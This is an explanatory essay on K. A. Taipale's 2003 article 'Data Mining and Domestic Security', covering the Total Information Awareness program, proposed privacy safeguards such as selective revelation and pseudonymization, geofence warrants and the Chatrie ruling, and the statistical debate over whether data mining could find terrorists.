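# K. A. Taipale's "Data Mining and Domestic Security" (2003) and the Debate over Counterterrorism Data Mining

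## The program, the article and the two sides in 2003

Counterterrorism data mining is the use of software to search large collections of records, such as visa applications, airline bookings and bank transfers, for signs that someone is planning an attack. It became the subject of public dispute in the United States in 2002 and 2003 over a Pentagon research program called Total Information Awareness (TIA). Congress ended TIA in the autumn of 2003. That December, the lawyer K. A. Taipale argued in *Data Mining and Domestic Security* that the government could run such searches and still protect privacy if engineers designed the protections into the software from the start.

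### Total Information Awareness

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched TIA in 2002 and housed it in its new Information Awareness Office. The office's director was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser and a central figure in the Iran–Contra affair.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, politicians and the press faulted the security agencies for failing to "connect the dots". But Poindexter said in an August 2002 speech, which the National Academies quote in *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program*, that one of the problems was "to know which dots to connect". He reasoned that people planning an attack must travel and must buy, rent and apply for things, and that these transactions leave records in databases. The September 11 hijackers were the model case. According to the National Academies, they had taken flight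 training with an interest in level flight but not in takeoff or landing, bought one-way tickets late and in cash, received deposits from abroad, and left telephone records that connected them. None of this was unlawful by itself, but software that linked these facts in time might have raised the alarm.

DARPA described the project as having three parts: translation software to let analysts search foreign-language publications quickly, data search and pattern recognition tools to find signs of planning in "vast quantities of transaction data", and collaboration tools to let analysts in different agencies work on a problem together. TIA itself was the effort to combine these parts into one prototype. It drew on neighboring projects in Poindexter's office, each of which Taipale describes. Genisys was meant to let an analyst query many separate databases as if they were one. Evidence Extraction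 and Link Discovery would start from a suspicious report and trace its connections. Scalable Social Network Analysis was meant to distinguish terrorist groups from other groups by the structure of their contacts. Genisys Privacy Protection was to develop tools for hiding identities and recording misuse. Critics and reporters tended to call the whole collection "TIA".

The program had bad publicity. The office's first logo showed an all-seeing eye looking at the globe, with the Latin motto for "knowledge is power". In November 2002 the *New York Times* columnist William Safire wrote that the program had $200 million to compile dossiers on 300 million Americans. Taipale considers this a caricature, but he notes that DARPA's own descriptions conflicted. One of its web pages described "a large-scale counter-terrorism database", which gave readers some reason to fear a central file, while DARPA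 promised in its report to Congress that it would not create a new "megadatabase".

In February 2003 Congress demanded a report on the program and restricted its deployment. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. In September the House and Senate negotiators on the defense budget directed that the Information Awareness Office "be terminated immediately". In section 8131 of the budget act, which the National Academies reprint, Congress forbade spending on TIA under either name, on any successor program anywhere in the federal government, and on the individual components that DARPA had developed.

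The same section made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", as described in a classified annex, which could still receive money. Agencies could use those tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who are not US citizens. Congress therefore ended the part of this research that DARPA was doing in the open, but allowed the rest to continue.

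Taipale dates the signing to October 1, 2003, a day late. The U.S. Congress's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) and the official text of Bush's *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) are both dated September 30. The error probably comes from the White House's *Statement by the President* (2003), an October 1 press release that opens with the word "Today".

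### The article

Taipale had worked as a lawyer at Davis Polk & Wardwell and as an investment banker at Lazard. He had also founded a small private research organization, the Center for Advanced Studies in Science and Technology Policy, which he ran as executive director. He announced the final draft on September 15, 2003, and said it was about 39,000 words long, so he had written most of it while TIA still existed. The abstract he circulated that month contains only the argument about design; the published abstract adds a warning that abandoning government research would eventually leave people with less privacy. The printed article, in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, has 83 pages and 344 footnotes, and much of the reasoning is in the notes.

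Taipale says that his purpose is "not to critique or endorse any particular proposed use" of the technology. He uses two government projects as examples, TIA and the airline passenger screening system CAPPS II, and repeats the disclaimer for both. He also states his "firm belief" that shutting down TIA was "ill-conceived and short-sighted". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can regret the end of a research project without endorsing the use of what it might have produced. Still, Taipale is arguing for a position as well as surveying the subject.

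### What counts as data mining

Much of the dispute depended on what people meant by "data mining". In popular use the term means any automated search for useful patterns in data, and Taipale mostly follows that usage. Specialists use it more narrowly, for finding something that no single record contains, such as a rule or a grouping, whereas an ordinary database query returns existing records. A standard definition, which he quotes, requires the results to be "implicit, previously unknown, and potentially useful".

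In one of Taipale's examples, an analyst gives the software the names of the nineteen hijackers and lets it group them without preset categories. It might report overlapping clusters of Saudi citizens, student visa holders and flight school students. The analyst has then derived a model from the data. In another example, the analyst searches a much larger database for every Saudi citizen on a student visa who attends flight school and spent time in Afghanistan under the Taliban. This step applies a model to new people. Specialists call it inference or decision-making and treat it as separate from mining.

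The difference matters because the two steps affect different people. Analysts can derive a model from records about known terrorists or from invented scenarios, and the result is a general pattern with no names in it. Taipale allows that they might sometimes also process innocent people's records to learn what normal behavior looks like, but he sees little harm if no person reads an individual record. To apply the model, however, the software must search the records of everyone in the database. Taipale concedes that this step "may directly implicate the issue of the non-particularized search", meaning a search that does not begin with a reason to suspect anyone in particular. The critics' objection therefore still applies to the second step, even if it applies less to the first.

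Taipale also distinguishes searches by where they begin. A subject-based search starts from a known person, place or thing and looks for links, such as other people who used the same address or called the same telephone number. A pattern-based search starts from a model of suspicious behavior and looks for unknown people who fit it. Detectives do both by hand when they follow a suspect's associates or watch likely places for a familiar method of crime. Taipale calls data mining in law enforcement "the computational automation of traditional investigative skills". He also uses the distinction to sort the objections, linking subject-based searches to worries about joining scattered records and pattern-based searches to worries about suspicion.

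The Transportation Security Administration was developing CAPPS II to screen airline passengers before they reached the airport. The system would take each passenger's name, address, date of birth and telephone number from the reservation, check commercial databases to confirm the passenger's identity, and check government databases to produce a threat score. A green score meant ordinary screening, yellow meant closer screening, and red meant referral to the police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, attacked CAPPS II as data mining. Taipale answers that it was not data mining in the strict sense, because it started with a named passenger and matched that passenger against records.

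Taipale is right about the label if the agency described its own system accurately, which he takes for granted. But he acknowledges in a footnote that the threat score could itself rest on a mined pattern or on a profile of terrorists that someone had drawn up, although the program did not require either. He also thinks that the correct label leaves open whether the agency may "systematically and indiscriminately automate" a check that it could probably make lawfully on one person at a time. Congress had doubts too. The Homeland Security budget act, which Bush signed on October 1, withheld money for CAPPS II until Congress's own auditors had reported on it. Bush said in his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), which Taipale quotes, that he would treat that condition as advisory.

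### The case against

The opponents' central complaint was that the programs would search the records of people the government had no reason to suspect. Kate Corrigan of the ACLU, whom Taipale quotes, said that such programs broke with "the right to be left alone unless your government has just cause". Daniel Solove, a legal scholar of privacy, explained that the government normally needs a factual basis for believing that a particular person may have broken the law before it investigates that person, and that this requirement keeps its very large investigative powers in check. In a pattern-based search, the government instead looks through everybody's records to find someone to suspect. Solove quoted the political scientist Priscilla Regan's point that computer matches "investigate everyone, and most people who are investigated are innocent".

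Combining records can give the holder power that the separate records do not, even when each record is harmless. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this in 1989, when it held that the FBI need not give a reporter a person's criminal history, although the entries were public records. The entries had what the Court called "practical obscurity" while they were scattered across courthouses and police stations, and a computerized summary would destroy it. Taipale's account of earlier history strengthens the worry. In 1965 federal budget officials proposed a single National Data Center, and by 1968 a public outcry had ended the plan. Americans continued to rely on the files being separate, and political pressure for a strong general privacy law never built up. Computer networks then connected the files anyway. The Constitution offered limited protection, because the Court had ruled in the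 1970s that people generally keep no Fourth Amendment privacy interest in records they have given to a bank or telephone company. For this reason the ACLU was not reassured by DARPA's promise to keep the databases physically separate, which it called "a distinction without a difference".

Data mining could do harm even if it led to no arrests. An advisory committee the Defense Department set up to examine TIA wrote in a December 2003 draft that "People act differently if they know their conduct could be observed." People who expect the government to analyze their travel and purchases may avoid protests or unpopular groups. Some critics added that requiring a warrant before an analyst saw a name would not prevent this, since an innocent person might still match a pattern by chance.

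Critics also worried about errors and abuse. The public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, wrote to Senators John Warner and Carl Levin in January 2003 to express reservations about TIA. The committee was concerned that insiders might misuse the system, that outsiders might break into it, and that people might be harmed if the software wrongly flagged them. Solove thought the usual image of Big Brother missed this side of the problem. He preferred a comparison to Kafka's *The Trial*, with its "bureaucratic indifference, arbitrary errors, and dehumanization".

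The complaint about joined records is the hardest of these to answer, because it would apply equally to a system that made no mistakes. The argument about chilling effects is easier to challenge. Taipale replies in a footnote that a search picking out terrorists and no one else could not chill lawful conduct. That seems logically right, but people would also have to believe the search was that accurate, and he does not suggest that any real system would be.

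### Taipale's thesis and his allies

Taipale accepts that the privacy concerns are legitimate but denies that they force a choice between privacy and security. He argues that a liberal state has a duty to provide both, and that it is wrong to picture them on a scale, where more of one means less of the other. In his view, warrants, audits and judicial review can control a search only if the software has features that let them do so. If a system shows an analyst either everything or nothing, a judge has no intermediate step to authorize. He therefore wants designers to build in rule-based processing, selective revelation, and strict controls on who may use the system and what it records about its users. He calls the protection that law alone provides "brittle" in the engineering sense, meaning that it fails completely at the first breach. If Congress outlawed these searches and then repealed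 the ban after another attack, agencies would adopt whatever tools the market had produced in the meantime, and those tools might lack the features that any privacy rule would need to work.

This sets him apart from some people who shared his hopes for the technology. Shane Ham and Robert Atkinson of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, held that technology is neutral toward privacy and that the right rules would contain it. Taipale's position also commits him to a premise, which he labels an assumption, that the government will end up using these tools whatever the critics do. In support, he cites the Internal Revenue Service, which was already using mining software to choose tax returns for audit; a Treasury unit that was searching financial transactions for money laundering; and the police in Richmond, Virginia, who were trying to anticipate crimes. These cases show that agencies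 would mine records they already held, or received for a defined purpose. They are weaker evidence that agencies were bound to search the general population's commercial records for terrorists, the use the opponents hoped to prevent.

Taipale's closest ally was Paul Rosenzweig of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who had drafted legal procedures to accompany the technical features. Rosenzweig wanted Congress to authorize any deployment after a public debate, and a judge to give approval before an analyst could learn a person's name. He also wanted a statute forbidding certain uses outside terrorism and national security cases. He was stricter on this point than Taipale, who asks for a "political consensus" about which activities justify preventive methods but leaves others to specify those activities.

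Committees of the ACM took different sides. A few months after its policy committee had warned the senators about TIA, the executive committee of its data mining group issued a statement, "Data Mining is NOT Against Civil Liberties", complaining that the bills then before Congress did not reflect a sound understanding of the field. The complaint was fair for one of them, the Data-Mining Moratorium Act of 2003, which did not define data mining. Another bill, which Senator Ron Wyden announced in July, would have barred database searches based solely on a "hypothetical scenario" about who might commit a crime. Taipale observes that this wording would also have covered the behavioral profiles that police had used for years.

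## How the safeguards were meant to work, and whether they would protect privacy

Taipale matched each of his design features to one of the critics' complaints. He proposed rule-based processing to address the joining of scattered records, selective revelation to address searches without suspicion, and strong credentials with audit logs to address misuse. He described these features in about eight pages near the end of the article, and much of what he described was research that had not yet been done.

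### The three features

Rule-based processing means attaching machine-readable rules to data and queries, so that software enforces who may use a record and for what purpose. In Taipale's version, an analyst's search would go to each database as a program that carried its legal authority. A warrant might open records that a subpoena would not, and access could also depend on the analyst's security clearance. To let the database check the program, Taipale points to proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it will stay within stated limits. The receiving computer can verify that proof without relying on the sender. The proof covers only what the program does, so it cannot show that a judge was right to sign the warrant.

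The records would carry rules too. A label might mark a record as belonging to a US citizen or as coming from a medical file, and it would stay attached when someone copied the record. Encryption could keep the contents unreadable until the software met the label's conditions. Taipale compares this to digital rights management, the technology publishers use to control copying, and suggests thinking of it as "privacy rights management". He acknowledges that existing records had no labels, and that nobody had settled how to label a new fact that software derives from several old ones. The second problem looks serious, because the purpose of data mining is to derive new facts.

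The scheme also depends on keeping the databases separate, which the ACLU had said would make no difference to privacy. Taipale replies that each owner of a separate database can apply its own access rules and keep its own log, which leaves no single point for an intruder or a rogue official to exploit. He also cites simulations by David Jensen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, in which software searched in several passes and needed much less data in the later ones. Such a system might start with fairly innocuous records and open sensitive ones only for the few people still in question. This is a good answer to the ACLU, provided that the owners can refuse a query and sometimes do.

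Under selective revelation, analysts first see data without identities. They see more detail only in steps, and someone must justify and authorize each step. Taipale separates three privacy interests: anonymity, secrecy and autonomy. By autonomy he means the freedom to act within the law without surveillance, and he treats it as the interest most worth protecting. He argues that if software reads a record but no official can connect it to a person, that person keeps both anonymity and autonomy.

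Credentials and audit logs were meant to guard against misuse by insiders. Analysts would have to prove who they were, and every database would log their searches in a form they could not alter. The logs would also need to be encrypted, because a list of searches reveals whom the government is looking at. DARPA was studying a device for this purpose, called a "privacy appliance," which would sit on top of a database, enforce the access rules and keep the log. An oversight body would control it. Taipale also wanted software to search the logs for unusual behavior. He remarks in a footnote that this kind of analysis is better suited to "watching the watchers" than to finding terrorists, because it works best where normal behavior is easy to define. The logs would deter misuse only if someone outside the agency read them and could act on them.

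### One query, step by step

Taipale's example starts with several known terrorists. Software analyzes the links among them and produces a pattern of large chemical purchases combined with truck rentals. An analyst then asks whether the same pattern occurs elsewhere, and the software returns a yes or no without showing any names.

If a search finds a match, the analyst can run more searches of the same kind, then ask permission to see more about the matching records or to open another database. Taipale says the procedure for granting permission should depend on factors including the type of information, its source and the reliability of the pattern. If the match alone gives enough reason for suspicion, the analyst can seek a subpoena, a warrant or a court order. A farmer who bought fertilizer and rented a truck would also match, so whoever rules on the request has to decide how much a match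 proves. Unless the request is granted, the name stays hidden. Once it is granted, the software isolates the matching records in the original database without examining any others. The name is still only a lead, and Taipale would not let a match trigger an arrest or a blacklisting without further investigation by ordinary means. For people placed on a watch list, he suggests notice, time limits and a right of appeal to a federal court.

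Taipale does not make it entirely clear who makes the decision. He says the query would follow "the appropriate legal or administrative procedures", which could cover a subpoena, and officials can usually get a subpoena on much less evidence than a warrant. In the next paragraph he adopts Rosenzweig's stricter rule that a judge must approve first. The choice matters because an agency's own supervisor is a weaker check than a judge. Solove, whom Taipale cites on this point, valued warrants because they make officials write down their reasons in advance, which stops them from "dreaming up post hoc rationalizations".

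The chemical purchase and the truck rental in the example would normally be in different companies' records, and the software has to link both records to the same person. It can do this without the person's name, but only if both records use the same stand-in for it. The records in the example are therefore pseudonymous rather than anonymous, a distinction that Taipale did not develop until his next article.

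### Where the ideas came from

Taipale did not invent these features and does not claim to have done so. For selective revelation, the protection of audit logs and one approach to labeling data, he draws on *Security with Privacy*, a study for DARPA dated December 13, 2002, a month after Safire's column. The study dealt only with the technology. Taipale's additions were mostly legal, matching each feature to the complaint it addresses and showing where a subpoena or a warrant would fit.

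DARPA had also started to fund the work. Its Genisys Privacy Protection project was meant to give analysts transaction records without identities, "exposing identity only if evidence warrants" and only after someone had authorized it. Taipale says the project was seeking to develop the technologies he advocates. Congress closed it along with the rest of TIA, which explains much of his anger at the program's end.

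The Electronic Frontier Foundation called DARPA's promises "lip service" and complained that DARPA's report to Congress never discussed whether the protections were likely to work. Taipale answers that agencies are reluctant to share data because a shared record can expose a secret source, so they need access controls and labels and will build them whatever they think of privacy. This is persuasive for rules about which agency may see what, but less so for selective revelation, because an agency that wants to hide its sources from other agencies has no similar reason to hide citizens' names from its own analysts.

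### Stand-ins for names

Taipale's next long treatment of the subject, *Technology, Security and Privacy*, appeared in the 2004–2005 volume of the Yale Journal of Law and Technology. It uses the term "the privacy divide" for the point at which someone connects behavior with a person. Taipale proposes controlling this point with anonymization, which would protect data that an agency wants to share or analyze, and pseudonymization, which would protect people when someone asks them to identify themselves.

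Taipale's example is a driver's license on a smart card. At a traffic stop, the card would show the officer a certificate that the holder may drive, and would check a coded identifier against a list of wanted people. If there were no match, the officer would not learn the driver's name. A trusted third party would know who the driver was and could disclose it under set conditions, an arrangement called identity escrow. The same card could tell a bartender the holder's age and nothing else. Taipale says that a national identity card built this way could improve privacy over existing methods. He also notes that if the card logs each police check, the driver has proof of what the officer looked up, but someone could later use the log against the driver.

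The 2003 article already describes the step-by-step release of identity, and its chemical purchase example works only with stand-ins. But it seems to come closest to naming them in a footnote that quotes DARPA's plan for "'aliasing' methods". The idea that a person might present a stand-in to a police officer, instead of an agency applying one to files it already holds, comes from the Yale article.

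In the Yale article, Taipale also corrects an overconfident claim he made in 2003 about one-way hashing, in which a mathematical function turns a name into a string of characters. A company and an agency can compare their strings to find matches without exchanging names. He had written that nobody could reverse the process. He now explains that an attacker can get around this by hashing every possible input and looking for the results in the other party's list. This would be trivial with birth dates, since a century contains only about 36,500 of them.

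The usual defense is "salt", a secret random string that both parties add to each entry before hashing it. But both parties need the same salt to match their lists, and either can then use it to run the attack on any list it receives. Salt therefore protects the lists from outsiders but does little to restrain the agency, the party that worried the critics. In a footnote, Taipale mentions a better arrangement, in which the two sides send their hashed lists to an independent third party for comparison. If the third party never gets the salt and the agency never gets the company's list, neither can carry out the attack alone.

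Hashing the name also leaves the rest of the record unchanged. If only one person in a county bought a large quantity of some chemical on Tuesday and rented a truck on Thursday, anyone who knows who rented the truck can work out who bought the chemical. DARPA's privacy appliance was supposed to block queries that would single someone out. But an analyst can still do so by combining several queries that are harmless individually, and the appliance cannot account for what the analyst has learned elsewhere. Detailed purchase records would often not be anonymous by Taipale's definition, which requires that nobody can connect a record to a person even "by combining the transaction with other data".

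In another footnote, he concedes that there is "a constant tension" between analyzing such data and re-identifying the people in it. Better analysis makes re-identification easier, because both consist of making sense of data. He also says that it was still a research question whether software could find unknown patterns at all in data stripped of identities. He concludes that designers should put enough layers between the analyst and the name for the law to intervene, and should not expect absolute secrecy. This aim is reasonable, but more modest than the 2003 article suggests. Selective revelation would slow down honest analysts and leave evidence of abuse. It would not make the people in the records unidentifiable, though, and Taipale's argument that a machine search leaves anonymity intact depends on something close to that.

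### The masked runner

Even if the names stayed hidden, Solove's objection to searching everyone's records would remain. Taipale answers with an analogy. When a police officer sees someone in a mask running down a public street, the law governs what the officer may do next, but does not require the officer to "close his eyes". The officer also does not invade the privacy of other people on the street by seeing them. Similarly, Taipale argues, software that flags a suspicious trail in a database has not investigated the people whose trails it passed over. Whether the government may then question the person who left the trail depends on whether the suspicion is reasonable, which courts decide all the time.

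Taipale admits that the analogy works only if the database is like a public street, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. An officer sees one street at one moment, and the people on it know they can be seen. A database can cover years of a person's life, and the government can go back through it after deciding what to look for. Someone also has to direct the software to search, whereas the officer was already on the street. He says that no individual is "scrutinized" until there is a match, which is true if only human attention counts. But Solove was concerned with the power that the search gives the government, which is the same whether a person or a program reads the records.

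In the Yale article Taipale goes further, suggesting that secret surveillance might not affect privacy at all if the person never learns of it and suffers no consequence, because it leaves the person's choices unchanged. Few of his opponents would accept this argument. It would also be hard to apply to a program that Congress had debated in public, as he wanted, because people would then know that the government might be searching their records.

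He has a stronger argument from precedent. The Supreme Court has said individual suspicion is not an "irreducible requirement" of the Fourth Amendment, and has allowed police to stop drivers at sobriety checkpoints without it. So Solove's principle has exceptions. But a checkpoint stop is brief and in plain view, unlike a search through years of purchases.

The street analogy also creates a problem for Taipale's safeguards. In 2003 the law treated many commercial records much like the street, under the third-party doctrine, which came from 1970s rulings on bank and telephone records. As Taipale notes in a footnote, the government can normally obtain such records from the business with a subpoena, without violating the customer's rights, unless a statute provides otherwise. But those records include the name on the truck rental, so if the doctrine lets software read the rental record without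 a warrant, it also lets an official read the name without one. If the record instead deserves enough protection that a judge must approve the release of the name, it is hard to see why the first search needs no approval. Taipale's scheme requires an intermediate level of protection, which the Constitution, as courts then read it, did not provide.

Congress could have required a court order. Taipale notes that federal law already required one for cable television records, and Rosenzweig wanted a statute for this purpose. Taipale calls the choice of standard a policy question that does not depend on the technology. That is fair, but it means that the judicial approval central to his scheme would have been required only if Congress chose to require it. Congress could also have dropped the requirement after the next attack, which is the weakness he finds in protection by law alone. The software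 would at least have still supported judicial approval if Congress later restored the requirement.

In September 2003, reporters revealed that JetBlue had given raw passenger records to an outside firm, contrary to its own privacy policy. The firm combined them with household income and other personal data to sort passengers into types such as "short-trippers" and "high spenders". Taipale says the analysis was not necessarily harmful, because it produced only categories, and that anonymizing the data could have met the legitimate concerns. He is probably right, but nothing obliged JetBlue to anonymize the records before handing them over, so its passengers did not get that protection.

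### Geofence warrants

Police and Google later used a procedure that resembles selective revelation for geofence warrants, which require a company to say which phones were near a crime scene at about the time of the crime. Google worked out the procedure with law enforcement officials, independently of Taipale, as requests for location data multiplied. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, in *Scientific American*, observes that such warrants "reverse the logic of most investigations", because the police begin with a place and a time instead of a suspect. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

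The Supreme Court considered one of them in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and the police could not identify him. A magistrate approved a warrant for location data from phones within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google first gave the police data for 19 users without names. The police picked nine, and Google sent their movements over two hours, both inside and outside the circle, again without names. The police then picked three, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential neighborhood right after it.

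The narrowing from 19 people to three is what Taipale hoped for, and the other 16 people's names stayed out of the file. But a record can reveal a lot without a name, since a trail that ends at a house comes close to identifying someone who lives there. The procedure also lacked the part he considered most important. The magistrate approved all three steps at the start. In the Court's account, the police chose whom to pursue at each step, and no judge looked at the list before Google released the names.

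Lower courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment. A panel of the appeals court held that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google, and the full appeals court then split seven to seven on that question. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a search. It had already held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police conduct a search when they obtain "days or months" of a suspect's location records, according to *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (NC Criminal Law, 2026). The new ruling extended this to a few hours.

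The decision weakens the masked runner argument, at least for phones. The Supreme Court relied on *Carpenter*'s reasoning that such records let the police "travel back in time" and that the tracking "runs against everyone", two ways in which a database differs from a street. The Fourth Amendment applied even to the early steps, which did not include names. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough, and rested on enough evidence, "at each step". This is roughly the review Taipale wanted from judges, but it comes years after the police obtained the names.

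The ruling gives much less protection to the person who bought the chemicals and rented the truck. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to location data partly because it considered such data "qualitatively different" from "telephone numbers and bank records", which leaves the older rule in place for ordinary business records. The Court also wrote that people do not give up their privacy just by using their phones in ordinary ways. Someone who rents a truck through an app might cite that statement, but the Court did not decide such a case. A geofence warrant also starts from a crime that has happened, whereas a search for a terrorist pattern may come before any crime, so the pattern itself has to supply the grounds for suspicion.

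The case also exposes a weakness in Taipale's plan for enforcing the rules, which was for judges to exclude evidence from unreasonable matches. In *Chatrie* the trial judge found a violation but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court left that issue for the appeals court to reconsider.

By then Google had changed its design. Since July 2025 it has stored this location history on users' devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for the data. This supports Taipale's belief that design can protect privacy where law is uncertain. But Google did this by giving up its access to the data, so the police cannot get the records from Google even in stages or with a judge's approval.

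## Whether the analysis could find terrorists

Selective revelation protects innocent people only if the software seldom flags them, because each match gives an analyst a reason to ask for a name. Critics of TIA argued that the software would flag so many innocent people that the searches would be useless as well as intrusive. In a December 2002 Salon article, which Taipale cites, Farhad Manjoo supposed that the software would judge people correctly 80% of the time, which he thought was probably too generous. At that rate, it would flag 48 million innocent people if applied to 240 million American adults.

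### Why rare events are hard to find

A much better test would not solve the problem. Suppose that 1,000 of the 240 million adults are terrorists, and that a test correctly classifies 99% of the terrorists and 99% of everyone else. It flags 990 terrorists, but also about 2.4 million innocent people, whom statisticians call false positives. Only about 0.04% of the people flagged are terrorists. The share is this small because there are about 240,000 innocent people for every terrorist, while a terrorist is only 99 times as likely as an innocent person to be flagged.

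An agency could run a second test on the people the first one flagged, and then a third. If each test is 99% accurate and its errors have nothing to do with the errors of the others, the list shrinks very quickly:

| Tests run | Terrorists still on the list | Innocent people still on the list | Terrorists' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 2,400,000 | 0.04% |
| Two | 980 | 24,000 | 4% |
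| Three | 970 | 240 | 80% |

The gain is much smaller if the tests make the same mistakes. Suppose one in ten of the first 2.4 million false positives is someone every test would wrongly flag, such as a farmer who buys fertilizer and rents a truck. Those 240,000 people would stay on the list however many tests the agency ran, and terrorists would never make up more than about 0.4% of it. Real tests would probably share many mistakes because they would use overlapping records and the same ideas about what looks suspicious.

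Critics sometimes got this point wrong too. The ACM's policy committee calculated that a 99.9% accurate system, run every month on the whole population, could wrongly flag as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, pointed out that the calculation treats each month's errors as independent, when the software would probably flag many of the same people again. They thought the committee's total might be as much as ten times too high, which would still leave about 300,000 people wrongly flagged.

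### Taipale's replies in 2003

Taipale calls the complaint about false positives "trite", because every investigation begins with more suspects than perpetrators. A footnote quotes the instructions to the board game Clue, which has six suspects. He would judge the software by whether it can narrow the field enough for ordinary detective work to find the terrorists before they act. This is the right test, but it makes the size of the list crucial. Checking 2.4 million people at one hour each would take 1,200 investigators about a year.

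Two rules would limit the harm to a person on the list, though neither would shorten the list. The first is to treat a match only as a lead, or as Taipale puts it, "investigative, not evidentiary". The second, which he also likes, was proposed by the Markle Foundation, which ran a task force on national security. It would put analysis and law enforcement in different agencies, so a second set of officials would have to take up a lead before anyone acted on it.

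Some critics worried more about bad records than about statistics. The ACLU cited a study that found errors in names or other identifying information in 10% of credit reports. Taipale answers that analysts routinely clean data before they mine it, and that making sure records all belong to the same person was already a "solved problem". He takes the phrase, by way of Rosenzweig, from Jeff Jonas, an engineer who later became one of the best-known critics of using data mining to find terrorists. But the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) calls this matching "surprisingly difficult and error-prone", since people change their names, clerks misspell them, and some people share a Social Security number. Such errors would damage a search for a known suspect's associates as well as a search for a pattern.

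Taipale's best reply is that nobody yet knew the error rate, and that finding it was one of the main purposes of TIA. He asks why, if a tool is "effective enough to sell books", we should not see whether it can help against terrorism. He accepts that a bad terrorism lead can do a lot of harm, while a bad book recommendation does none, and says this calls for stricter testing before anyone uses the tool. This is a good argument against stopping the research, but it gives no reason to expect the research to succeed.

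### A simulation of linked data

Taipale relies on Jensen and colleagues for technical support. They thought the critics were attacking a system that no competent engineer would build. The usual calculation treats people as unconnected individuals and classifies each one only once, as a yes or a no. Jensen and colleagues simulated software that ranked people by suspicion, examined the links between them, and ranked them again.

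Their main simulation had 5,000 imaginary people in 1,000 groups of five, the size of most of the September 11 hijacking teams. Each group had a 2% chance of being a terrorist cell, in which case all five members were terrorists. Each person had four outgoing links, which could represent telephone calls or a shared address, and on average half of these stayed inside the group. The software first gave everyone a score. Terrorists scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlapped a good deal. In the second pass, the software replaced each person's score with the average of that score and the scores of everyone linked to that person. An innocent person with an unusually high score would mostly be linked to people with low scores, so averaging would bring the score down. Links to the rest of the cell would raise a terrorist's low score.

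For any given share of terrorists caught, the second pass flagged fewer innocent people. In another version, the software first collected links only for the 2% of people with the highest scores, then for the people those links led to. This version was less accurate than the one using all the links, but it needed complete records on only about 10% of the population, which in the United States would still be 24 million adults.

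In the simulation, about one person in 50 was a terrorist. Jensen and colleagues say that even extremely high estimates for the United States were below one in 10,000. At the lower rate, the second pass would still beat the first, but the list would contain far more innocent people for each terrorist. With 1,000 terrorists among 240 million adults, by a calculation from their settings, a first pass that caught half of the terrorists would also flag about 16 million innocent people. In the most favorable case, where everyone is linked to all the other members of their group and to nobody outside it, the second pass would cut this to just under 100,000, or nearly 200 for each terrorist caught. A more accurate first score would help, but the simulation cannot show whether anyone could build one.

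The researchers acknowledged that their method gives almost no advantage against a terrorist who acts alone, and that members of a cell could avoid calling or paying each other, or use false identities to hide their links. The simulation also assumes that the first pass makes its mistakes at random across groups, which they say is "almost certainly false for many specific cases". If the software wrongly flags one member of a student club, it may flag the others for the same reason, and averaging their scores would then seem to confirm the mistake.

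They wrote that they did not intend "to prove that a proposed information awareness system could be effective". In his footnote on the simulation, Taipale reports the gain in accuracy without these caveats. The paper discloses that DARPA partly funded the work through its Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery project. The simulation does show, as intended, that the newspaper arithmetic was too simple.

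### Too few attacks to learn from

Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that there were too few terrorist attacks for software to learn what preparation for one looks like, a problem that better software could not so easily solve. Jonas was by then a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper directed information policy studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A credit card company has a vast number of past frauds to learn from, but major terrorist attacks came only once or twice every few years, and each differed from the last in planning and execution.

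The security writer Bruce Schneier had made a related argument that March in *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006). He noted that commercial data mining works where mistakes do little harm, since a false alarm about a credit card means only a telephone call for the customer. He compared the search for terrorist plots to looking for a needle in a haystack, saying that adding hay does not make the needle easier to find. He wanted people to choose what to investigate and then direct the computers.

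Neither argument rejects all computer analysis. Jonas and Harper wanted agencies to get better at finding and combining information about specific suspects, which is subject-based inquiry. Their main example was September 11. The government already had information about key members of the plot, and the hijackers had many ties to one another. The Technology Liberation Front blog post *Finding Suspects Isn't the Problem* (2006) reprints some of their evidence: the hijackers shared post office boxes and frequent flyer numbers, and used shared addresses and telephone numbers for their reservations. Two of them, al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, lived together in San Diego. An investigator who began with one name could have followed these links to others.

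This makes Jonas's two appearances in the debate easier to reconcile. The "solved problem" that Taipale had cited was matching records to one person, which a search that starts from a suspect needs. The September 11 example benefits from hindsight, though, because investigators in 2006 knew which shared addresses had mattered. An analyst in the summer of 2001 would have seen many others too.

### The 2007 Senate hearing

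Taipale and Harper both testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on January 10, 2007. Harper (2007) warned that the high rate of false positives would expose Americans to investigation for lawful behavior. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, spent a long part of his testimony answering the Cato paper.

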